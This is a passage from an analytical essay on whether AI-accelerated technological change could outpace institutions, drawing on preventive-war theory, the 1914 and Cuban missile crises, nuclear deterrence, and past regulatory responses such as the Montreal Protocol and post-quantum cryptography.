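Powell finds the same mechanism in other situations. If striking first brings a large advantage, a country that waits gives that advantage to its rival, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Conceding something militarily useful, such as the Golan Heights, can also shift power. Powell adds a reason for war that doesn't involve such a shift. A country may fight because defending itself year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If each generation of weapons became obsolete in three years instead of ten, deterrence would cost more, which would strengthen this reason to fight.

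### The same shift at different speeds

Suppose war destroys a fifth of the income (*d* = 0.2) and *D* is 0.95. The threshold is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If A's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 in one period, the left side is 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.365, which is above the threshold, so war follows.

Now spread the same rise evenly over four periods. The first step, from 0.3 to 0.4, gives 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.08, and the later steps give even less. Each step passes Powell's test. But B can look further ahead than one period. Even if A handed over all the income for four periods, A would then be strong enough to secure its larger share for good. To test the whole shift, *D* has to be raised to the fourth power, because A's gain is four periods away:

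0.95⁴ × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.27.

This is still above 0.25, so B still attacks. Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) shows that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist, because many small changes add up.

| Periods the rise from 0.3 to 0.7 takes | Left side of the condition for the whole shift | War (threshold 0.25)? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.365 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.27 | Yes |
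| 5 | 0.24 | No |
| 10 | 0.12 | No |

If a period is a year, speeding up technology threefold could turn a 12-year shift into a four-year one. The left side would rise from 0.08 to 0.27, and two countries that would have stayed at peace would go to war. A shift shortened from 30 years to 10 would stay below the threshold. In this model, as with dismissals in a shrinking occupation, faster change does harm only if it crosses a threshold.

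The size of the shift matters as well as its speed. A rise from 0.3 to 0.5 cannot cause war in this example even if it happens overnight, because 0.2 is below the threshold. A slow shift is safer in the model only because leaders care less about the distant future, so very patient leaders would be almost as alarmed by a slow decline as by a fast one. If *D* is 0.99, for example, the rise to 0.7 has to be spread over about 24 periods to avoid the danger of war. The model leaves out other benefits of slowness, such as time to find allies or develop a countermeasure.

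If war would destroy half the income or more, the threshold is at least 1, which the left side can never reach. No shift in power, however fast, would make a preventive war worthwhile. A full nuclear exchange would presumably destroy more than half of whatever is at stake, so Powell's argument applies to nuclear rivals only if the attacker expects to escape most of the retaliation.

The model also assumes that B sees the shift coming. If A discovers a new weapon and deploys it before B finds out, B has no opportunity for a preventive war. The danger arises when B learns of the weapon before A has deployed it, as might happen with the submarine sensor. If fitting aircraft with the sensor took five years, the rival would have five years to act. Tools that sped up discovery but not procurement would create more such delays between discovery and deployment, and faster procurement would shorten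 them.

Sarah Kreps makes a related argument about the race to build general AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers. She thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before general AI is built, when governments may misjudge each other's capabilities, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same collection, arguing that competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. In Powell's terms, the effect of speed depends on which part of the process speeds up.

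### Railways and the crisis of 1914

Speed might also lead to war by leaving leaders too little time to think, even if the long-term balance of power stays the same. The usual example is the start of the First World War. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were fighting as well.

Railways allowed each army to gather millions of men at the frontier on timetables that staff officers had spent years preparing. A country that started late risked facing a fully assembled enemy. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could deploy its whole army, and the plan required troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège in the first days. Mobilisation therefore meant war almost at once for Germany, and every day that Russia mobilised without a German response used up time the plan depended on.

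In *War by Time-Table* (1969), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that the mobilisation plans of 1914 took the decision to go to war out of statesmen's hands. Other historians disagree. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders knowingly accepted the risk of a great war. Marc Trachtenberg's *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1991) holds that leaders on all sides understood what mobilisation would lead to when they ordered it.

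An episode on 1 August gives each side some support. Kaiser Wilhelm II, who briefly believed that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France, wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Hermann von Staabs, who had run the army's railway section, later published a book arguing that the railways could have moved much of the army east. The general staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment in 1913, so it lacked an alternative partly by its own choice.

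Leaders could still order restraint. On 30 July the French prime minister, René Viviani, had troops withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, an order that General Joffre later reversed. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) cites the withdrawal as an example of a country deliberately reducing its ability to attack first.

The shortage of time is also hard to separate from the shift in power. German generals feared that Russia's army and its new strategic railways, due for completion around 1917, would soon make their own war plan unworkable. The railways thus gave them a reason to fight sooner as well as to decide quickly. The timetables probably narrowed the choices in the last few days before the war, but the case does not show that the same leaders would have kept the peace given another month. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, thinks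 there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident.

### The Cuban missile crisis at ten times the speed

In 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war for 13 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the same crisis happening ten times faster. It lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an ultimatum from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believes that war has begun, and Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on board, has less than an hour to talk him out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

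The president's brother Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a quite different course, "filled with far more risks". He was judging his own side's success, but his account fits what historians know of the discussions. Many of the president's advisers favoured an air strike at first, and the group later moved towards a naval blockade.

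The tenfold version exaggerates what would happen in the tool-only world. At the threefold speed-up that tools might conceivably achieve, 13 days would shrink to a little over four. More importantly, faster research does not shorten every crisis in proportion. Kennedy faced a deadline partly because the Soviet Union's bargaining power would have risen sharply once the missiles were ready to fire. If engineers could have prepared the launch sites three times as fast, he would have had less time to negotiate. But a crisis over a blockade or a border incident has no such deadline, and better drugs and batteries would not shorten it.

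How much time leaders have to decide depends more on a few military technologies than on the general pace of invention. Land-based missiles, an old technology, take less than 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. New technology could leave leaders even less time, but better sensors could give them more warning or more confidence in the warning they get.

One panellist at a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research argued that delay in responding to a possible nuclear escalation can calm it, because messages that pass through diplomats give both sides time for restraint. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises the meeting, contrasts this with the US defense department's strategy of adopting AI as fast as possible. The summary records expert opinion and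 does not measure how much delay is enough.

Rapid changes in weapons could also leave leaders less time to decide what to do, even if crises lasted as long as before. Leaders handle crises partly by remembering similar ones. If they faced unfamiliar weapons in each crisis, officials with the same 13 days as in the Cuban missile crisis would have to spend more of them finding out what the new weapons could do. Leaders could then make serious mistakes even if they acted reasonably on what they knew.

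### Whether new technology could expose nuclear forces

Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the most serious version of the argument, which is about nuclear deterrence. They were concerned that AI could help an attacker find hidden weapons, and the Federation of American Scientists shares that concern.

An attacker could escape retaliation by destroying all the rival's weapons, cutting the communications that carry launch orders, or shooting down whatever the rival launches. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who have both worked on technology and national security, concluded in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI could help with each of these but is unlikely to make any of them reliable.

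Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works in seawater, so navies mostly listen for sound. But modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. However, the search would cover tens of millions of square miles, and the other side could jam or sabotage sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

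Trucks that carry missiles are easier targets. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Narrow AI tools are good at sorting through such data and could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But even here, some countermeasures are cheap, such as decoy trucks, netting over roads and driving faster.

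An attacker would also have to find all of its rival's nuclear forces at once. If a country has ten missile submarines at sea and its rival has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a 99% chance, it is still almost 10%. By Winter-Levy's figures, a single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

Missile defence faces similar problems, because decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cited an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. A country facing a better defence could also deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop.

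The interviewees were least certain about cyberattacks. An attacker that disrupted a rival's command network might gain time to find the rival's submarines and trucks. But the attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery. Disrupting the network also might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order it if the government has been destroyed.

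Fearon, who posed the 1995 puzzle, reaches much the same conclusion in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" for anything from today's machine learning to superintelligence, so his argument also covers narrow tools. He stresses that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together, so no computer could reliably estimate its chance of success. He adds that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy navies.

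AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposite view. Even so, it lists many things an attacker must do simultaneously, including preventing the victim from launching as soon as it detects the attack, tracking and destroying submarines within minutes, and finding every mobile launcher.

The sceptics have the stronger case about whether a disarming strike could succeed, provided the threatened country has time to respond. Nearly all the countermeasures they cite take time, and a navy cannot move its submarines to a lake in a month. Lalwani acknowledges that a very fast advance in AI could change the calculation. In a partial precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but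 the US advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike, and no war resulted. This is evidence that militaries can lag behind a threat to their deterrent for years without disaster.

Weaker threats to a country's ability to retaliate could still be dangerous. Powell's condition suggests that the exposed country would not start a full-scale preventive war, since its rival could still retaliate and do prohibitive damage. The danger would come in a crisis, when the exposed country believed it might lose its weapons within hours. It might spread them out, give commanders more freedom to fire, or launch on an unconfirmed warning. Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear is more likely than a planned attack to cause nuclear war, and warns that the arms race to restore secure retaliation would carry its own risks.

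Leaders' beliefs about a technology can matter as much as its actual capabilities. A government that wrongly thought its submarines could be detected would be just as frightened as one that was right. Rapid change leaves less time to correct such mistakes. But technology could also help. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists more reliable warning and more resilient deterrence among the effects of AI and related technologies, along with new weaknesses in nuclear forces and new paths to escalation.

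### Bargaining over the shift itself

Powell's model allows the two countries to bargain over income but not over power. Chadefaux asks why the rising country does not agree to limit its rise. It could cancel a weapons programme or pull troops back from a border, and its promise would then be credible because it would no longer have the strength to break it. Chadefaux proves that in a model where countries can trade their military resources freely, every equilibrium is peaceful, however large or rapid the shift in power. Naval powers did something similar in 1922, when they agreed to limit their fleets and scrap warships.

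This is the most important theoretical objection to the harm premise, because it implies that speed alone cannot explain a war. Something must also prevent the countries from negotiating over the shift. Chadefaux discusses several possible obstacles:

- **Knowledge and skill.** A country can destroy ships, but it cannot give up what its officers and engineers know.
- **Indivisible weapons.** The first nuclear weapon changes the balance abruptly, and there is no half-measure between having it and not having it.
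- **Economic growth.** The same factories and income raise living standards and military strength, and few governments would accept slower growth to reassure a neighbour.
- **Unequal patience.** If the rising country cares less about the future than the declining one, it may refuse concessions today that would have kept the peace.

The first and third obstacles would be common in the tool-only world. The navy that owns the submarine sensor cannot forget how to make the crystal. It can agree to build only 20 aircraft that carry the sensor, and its rival can count them. But if the same crystal is in every hospital scanner, the rival must also worry about how quickly the navy could build more. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the Kreps and colleagues collection, make this argument about AI itself. They argue that its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that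 inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets to verify an agreement.

Chadefaux's model also assumes that states reach bargains instantly. Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years to research and negotiate when they depended on verification. Suppose an agreement takes four years. Two countries can settle a twelve-year shift in power while most of it is still to come, but a four-year shift will be over by the time they finish negotiating. Speed matters here because negotiation is slow, which is how the lag premise enters the theory of war. A faster way to negotiate and verify agreements would therefore remove part of the danger.

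Rapid shifts in power might harm weaker countries even when stronger ones strike a bargain that prevents war. When Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, the two powers and Prussia restored the balance in 1772 by dividing part of Poland among themselves.

### How often shifts in power end in war

Most shifts in power pass without war. Powell cites a data set with 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, when the relative strength of countries was constantly changing. The United States overtook Britain without fighting it. Nine countries besides the United States have built nuclear weapons, about as sudden a gain in power as a country can make, and none suffered a major preventive war because of it.

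This record is less reassuring than it looks, because the nine do not include countries whose nuclear programmes others stopped. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Chadefaux describes another bias. If governments restrain their own growth to avoid alarming rivals, many dangerous shifts never happen, and war is rare more because governments are cautious than because such shifts are safe. The record also comes from a period when technology advanced at its ordinary pace, so it is weak evidence about shifts three times as fast.

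Researchers who have studied the question for advanced AI mostly expect peace. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They think a country with general AI would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly than a country without it would be to attack to prevent a rival's monopoly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. By contrast, the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* starts from Fearon's two obstacles and finds a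 significant risk of war before one country develops superintelligence.

All three works are about general AI, which could in theory give one country a lasting lead in everything. A narrow tool would give it an advantage in one field, and rivals could often buy or copy a similar one. The motive for a preventive war should therefore be weaker without general AI. But the practical obstacles to an attack might be weaker too, since a single factory that makes a new sensor is a much easier target than a whole AI industry. Mueller counts sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations among the possible forms of preventive attack, and governments have used nearly all of them against rivals' weapons programmes. Such attacks seem a more likely result of rapid shifts in power than a deliberate invasion, though any of them could start a crisis in which leaders have little time to decide.

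## Cases in which institutions kept up

Governments and scientists have sometimes dealt with a dangerous technology before it caused the worst harm it could. If they could do so reliably, a lag between technology and law would matter much less. Optimists often cite the cases below, which therefore show institutions near their best.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1966 the US government announced that the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow. Such defences can weaken a rival's ability to retaliate, so each side had a reason to answer the other's interceptors with more missiles. US defense secretary Robert McNamara made this argument to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, but Kosygin rejected it because he saw nothing wrong with a country defending its people.

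Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each site. In 1974 they cut this to one site per country. The treaty is an example of what Chadefaux describes, rivals bargaining over military power itself. It was signed six years after the first public warning.

Slow construction helped institutions keep up with missile defences, which needed huge radars that took years to build and that satellites could easily see. In 1983 the United States spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The two sides argued about it for six years until the Soviet government admitted the violation, and the radar never came into operation. If the Soviet Union could have built it in a few months, it would have been finished before the argument began.

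Both countries were also giving up missile defences that didn't work very well, so the treaty is weaker evidence that rivals would give up a weapon they trusted. The United States closed its only site in 1976, after a few months of full operation. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal, mainly because he wanted defences against smaller adversaries such as North Korea, and the treaty ended in June 2002. No war followed, but in 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new Russian weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, as an answer to American missile defence.

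### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

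In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first warning. Diplomats were already negotiating before anyone discovered the ozone hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that they left the hole out of the talks because nobody had yet proved its cause. The two years between the discovery and the treaty, which people often cite as proof of how fast governments can act, therefore understate how long the response took.

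The Montreal Protocol was too weak at first, but it worked because its members could vote to tighten limits on gases it already covered, without each parliament having to ratify the change, and because expert panels regularly told them what had become feasible. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their own deadline to 1996.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, let its research on substitutes lapse in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the work once regulation looked likely again. Regulation thus helped to create a substitute, which made stricter rules affordable.

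### Aviation

In September 1908, Thomas Selfridge, an American army officer, became the first person to die in the crash of a powered aeroplane. Connecticut passed an aviation law in 1911, but the federal government did not license pilots or inspect aircraft until the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Airlines and manufacturers had asked for the law, and Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, remarked that theirs was the only industry that wanted to be regulated by the government. They wanted regulation because people who were afraid of crashes did not buy tickets.

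Flying became safe over several decades, largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators and manufacturers acted on the findings. After two British Comet jets broke up in the air in 1954, for example, engineers put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. Designers everywhere learned from the result. Airline safety researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

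The response to crashes is the best case for letting a technology spread first and regulating it as problems appear. This approach worked because everyone notices crashes and each one kills a limited number of people. Nobody can learn to manage nuclear war this way, because a single war could kill too many people.

### Recombinant DNA at Asilomar

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. That summer a group of them asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, such as a gut bacterium that carried genes from a tumour virus. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk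 of each experiment. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued similar rules in June 1976.

The NIH issued its rules on recombinant DNA three years after the warning, which is very quick, and before any known harm. But recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and the NIH relaxed the rules within a few years. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can pause their work and make rules in time, but not that the rules prevented a disaster.

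The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering for weapons. The pause among open, publicly funded laboratories had no effect on the Soviet government, which wanted the dangerous results.

### Post-quantum cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, and lets a website prove its identity. The usual methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer could. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public search for replacements in 2016 and published its first *post-quantum* standards in August 2024, before anyone is known to have built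 a quantum computer powerful enough to break the old methods.

Installing the new methods has been slower. In *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026) tested 10,000 internet addresses for each of seven common protocols. They found post-quantum support on 9.1% of web servers, 7.39% of staff-directory servers, and fewer than 1% of servers for email, remote desktops and the other protocols.

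Adoption is much higher when measured by traffic. Cloudflare, which carries data for a large share of the world's websites, uses post-quantum key agreement for 73% of human connections to its network, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Those connections still rely on the old mathematics to prove that a website is genuine. Adoption can be higher by traffic than by server because a few large companies can upgrade the busiest connections for millions of customers at once, while the servers behind them stay unchanged.

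Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Mind the Gap* (2026) after repeatedly testing a million web domains. Large infrastructure providers drove much of the progress, and national timetables had little to do with where it happened. The new methods caused no meaningful delay for users, so slower websites cannot explain why the remaining domains haven't adopted them. The companion site, UNSW's *Mind the Gap* (2026), records that the tests ended in March 2026, so adoption may have risen since.

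In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to protect the keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and to replace the digital signatures in those systems by the end of 2031. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the earlier target for the whole government was 2035. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use.

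Three days later a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) gave some details. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

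Nobody has publicly demonstrated a working attack, so it would be wrong to say that AI has broken encryption. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several common methods but does not call them broken, and it suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agency probably would not suggest this if it expected RSA of that size to fail soon. But Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said after a briefing that people should assume the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions.

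Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to use it, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

Another Anthropic study, published on 30 November, describes a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. The attack has no practical use today, but Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in those standards over the long run, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a newer post-quantum signature scheme that was not yet in use.

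General-purpose models made these discoveries, though a specialised mathematical tool might produce similar surprises. The institutions had prepared for quantum computers, and their preparations happened to suit this threat too. They were also lucky that the December weaknesses were in the old mathematics and not the new. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already replacing them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

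Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own migrations in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now, and Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. Rich technology companies can evidently shorten a lag greatly once they are worried. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that operators of critical infrastructure may lack the money or staff to do the same. Keyfactor sells help with such migrations, but the low figures for ordinary servers support his point.

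Even a quick migration cannot protect messages that spies have already copied. Suppose a government's messages must stay secret for ten years and its migration takes four. If a practical attack is 15 years away, every message is safe for as long as it needs to be. If the attack comes in five years, it exposes nine years' worth of messages, from the past five years and the next four. Finishing the migration in six months would reduce this to five and a half years' worth.

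### Warning time and response time

| Technology | First warning | First harm | Working response | Years from warning to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defences | 1966 | None clearly identified | Treaty, 1972 | 6 |
| CFCs | 1974 | Ozone hole, reported 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987; agreed phase-out, 1990 | 13 to 16 |
| Aeroplanes (US) | 1908 | 1908 | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 18 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | None known | NIH rules, 1976 | 3 |
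| Attacks on public-key cryptography | 1994 | None publicly known | Standards, 2024; migration unfinished | More than 32 |

These lags are not especially short. Several are as long as those that people cite as failures, such as the 12 years for high-frequency trading. The successes came mostly from early warnings about dangers that grew slowly. If *W* is the time from warning to serious harm and *L* the time from warning to a working response, the safety margin is *W* − *L*. If technology moves *k* times faster and institutions do not, the margin shrinks to

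*W*/*k* − *L*.

The ozone layer gives a rough example. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA and elsewhere simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol and found that it would have lost 17% of its ozone by 2020. If that loss counts as serious harm, *W* is 46 years. If the response that counts is the agreement to phase out CFCs, *L* is 16 years, which leaves a margin of 30 years. At three times the speed, *W* would have been about 15 years, and the agreement would have come slightly too late.

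The example may understate how soon institutions would have responded, because such fast growth in CFC use would presumably have opened the ozone hole sooner and frightened governments earlier. It still shows that a comfortable margin can disappear even when institutions perform just as well as before.

### Conditions for success

The successes share some of these conditions: few producers, measurable harm, an available substitute, time for trial and error, and rivals who stood to gain from an agreement. Only the ozone case clearly had all five. Some of these conditions would be more likely than others to hold if many technologies arrived at once.

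A new sensor or drug that requires a special factory would still have few producers, but cheap design tools would let more groups make products that don't need one. Having few producers also doesn't guarantee effective regulation, because a small group can be easy to regulate but can also organise easily against regulation. Leaded petrol, like CFCs, came from a few companies. Workers who made the lead additive died in 1924 and alternatives existed, but the last country to sell the fuel for cars stopped only in 2021.

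Measuring harm would get harder. After 1985, scientists sent expeditions to Antarctica to find out whether chlorine, the sun or changing winds had caused the ozone hole. If a dozen new chemicals had reached the upper atmosphere in the same decade, identifying the cause would have taken longer. Substitutes for harmful chemicals might become easier to find, because narrow tools are good at searching for molecules with certain properties. But a navy may not find a substitute for submarines that have become visible.

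Rapid technological change would most directly weaken learning by trial and error. Investigators might take two years to explain a crash, and their findings are much less useful if a new design replaces the aircraft after three years than if it stays in service for 20. But faster adoption would also produce evidence sooner, so the loss would be smaller for widely used products whose failures are obvious.

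Rivals could still gain from agreements, and several new technologies might help them to bargain, because a country ahead in sensors could trade restraint with one ahead in missiles. But the same few diplomats and experts would have to handle all the negotiations. The arms talks of 1972 show how negotiators can keep up with one technology and miss another that arrives at the same time. The talks limited missile defences and the number of missile launchers, but not the number of warheads on each missile, although the United States had begun to deploy missiles with multiple warheads in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union then added thousands of warheads.

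### Ways to shorten the lag

*Soft law* means guidelines, technical standards and codes of conduct that courts don't directly enforce. Asilomar is the usual example, and the legal scholar Gary Marchant has recommended soft law for fast-moving technologies. Experts can write or revise it in months. The main objection is that nobody has to obey it. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed with gene-edited babies until safety and public support were established, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two. Soft law works better when somebody who controls funding or access backs it, as the NIH did for recombinant DNA. It is least useful when a single person who ignores it can cause the harm.

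Legislators can also write a *sunset clause*, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. This removes outdated rules and makes it safer to pass a law early, while much is still unknown. But renewals take up the time of legislators who are already too slow. A parliament with 100 technology laws that each expire after five years has to review about 20 a year, and a parliament with 300 would have to review 60. Busy legislators may renew everything without reading it, or let something useful lapse. A US law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks expired in September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it temporarily.

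Standing expert bodies can save legislators some work by changing technical details without new legislation. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels did much to tighten its limits, and NIST had the staff to run an eight-year search for new cryptography. Their weakness is that the best experts often work for the companies concerned. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An agency that refused such help would need many more engineers of its own.

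That leads to spare capacity, which may matter more than any legal device. Suppose an agency can handle ten cases a year on average, and cases arrive at random. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a case's arrival to its completion, in years, as

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

If an agency can handle ten cases a year and five arrive, each takes about two and a half months. If nine arrive, each takes a year, even though the agency is still below capacity. If arrivals triple from five to 15, the backlog grows without end. Doubling the agency's capacity to 20 would be enough to bring the time back to about two and a half months.

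But unused capacity looks like waste. In 2006 California bought mobile hospitals and a stock of ventilators for a future epidemic, then cut the money to maintain them in 2011 to save a few million dollars a year. The state needed them in 2020. Cryptographers have a cheaper version of spare capacity called *agility*, which means building systems so that one algorithm can replace another without a redesign. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends it because cryptography is now developing faster than organisations are used to. An equivalent for jobs or nuclear deterrence is harder to imagine.

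### The technologies people survived

If a technology had destroyed civilisation, no historians would be left to record it, so the absence of such a case is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Disasters that fall short of this do leave people to record them, and if institutions failed at nearly everything, the record should contain many more large disasters than it does. This is a fair point in the optimists' favour.

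In some cases, institutions kept up partly through luck. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry could have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Crutzen thought this would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it. The same scientific and diplomatic effort would then have come too late.

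A good record of managing dangerous technologies gives only limited assurance about future ones. Suppose institutions handle 99% of such technologies well and the other 1% end in catastrophe. Over 120 technologies, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%, whether they arrive over ten years or thirty. If haste raises the failure rate to 2%, the chance rises to about 91%. A record of 40 technologies without a catastrophe would do little to distinguish these rates, since it would occur about 67% of the time at a 1% failure rate and 45% of the time at 2%.

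## Whether human control of the tools makes this world safer

The control premise says that human direction of the tools does not prevent the harm. One objection is that people who direct every tool might avoid even a failure rate of 1% or 2% per technology, because they could decline to use anything dangerous that a tool helps them find. Whether the premise is true depends on what people control.

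### One tool, one organisation and the overall result

*User control* is a person's command of a single tool. *Organisational control* is a firm, laboratory or army's command of all the tools its staff run. *Collective control* is a society's ability to steer the combined effects of everyone's tools.

In the tool-only world, users control their tools by definition. Organisations usually have control too, though a firm can lose it even with simple software. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because a faulty update triggered many unwanted orders and its staff could not immediately work out how to stop them.

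Even perfect user control and organisational control do not guarantee collective control. For example, 20 insurers might sell flood cover to 1,000 households. Floods cost 900 of the households an average of $500 a year each and the other 100 an average of $5,500. The insurers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they charge everyone the average of $1,000 (ignoring running costs and profit). Then one insurer buys a tool that predicts each house's flood risk, and offers the low-risk households cover for $600. They switch, and the other insurers have to buy similar tools to win them back. Competition soon drives the price to $500 for low-risk households and $5,500 for the rest.

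Every insurer in this example approves its own prices and can switch off its tool at any time. But an insurer that switched off its tool and went back to charging $1,000 would attract only the households at high risk, and lose $4,500 a year on each. The market changes even if one firm stops using the tool, so the case meets the test for structural risk. The change has some benefits, since 900 households save $500 each and high prices discourage people from building where it floods. But 100 households can no longer afford insurance, and nobody decided that this should happen.

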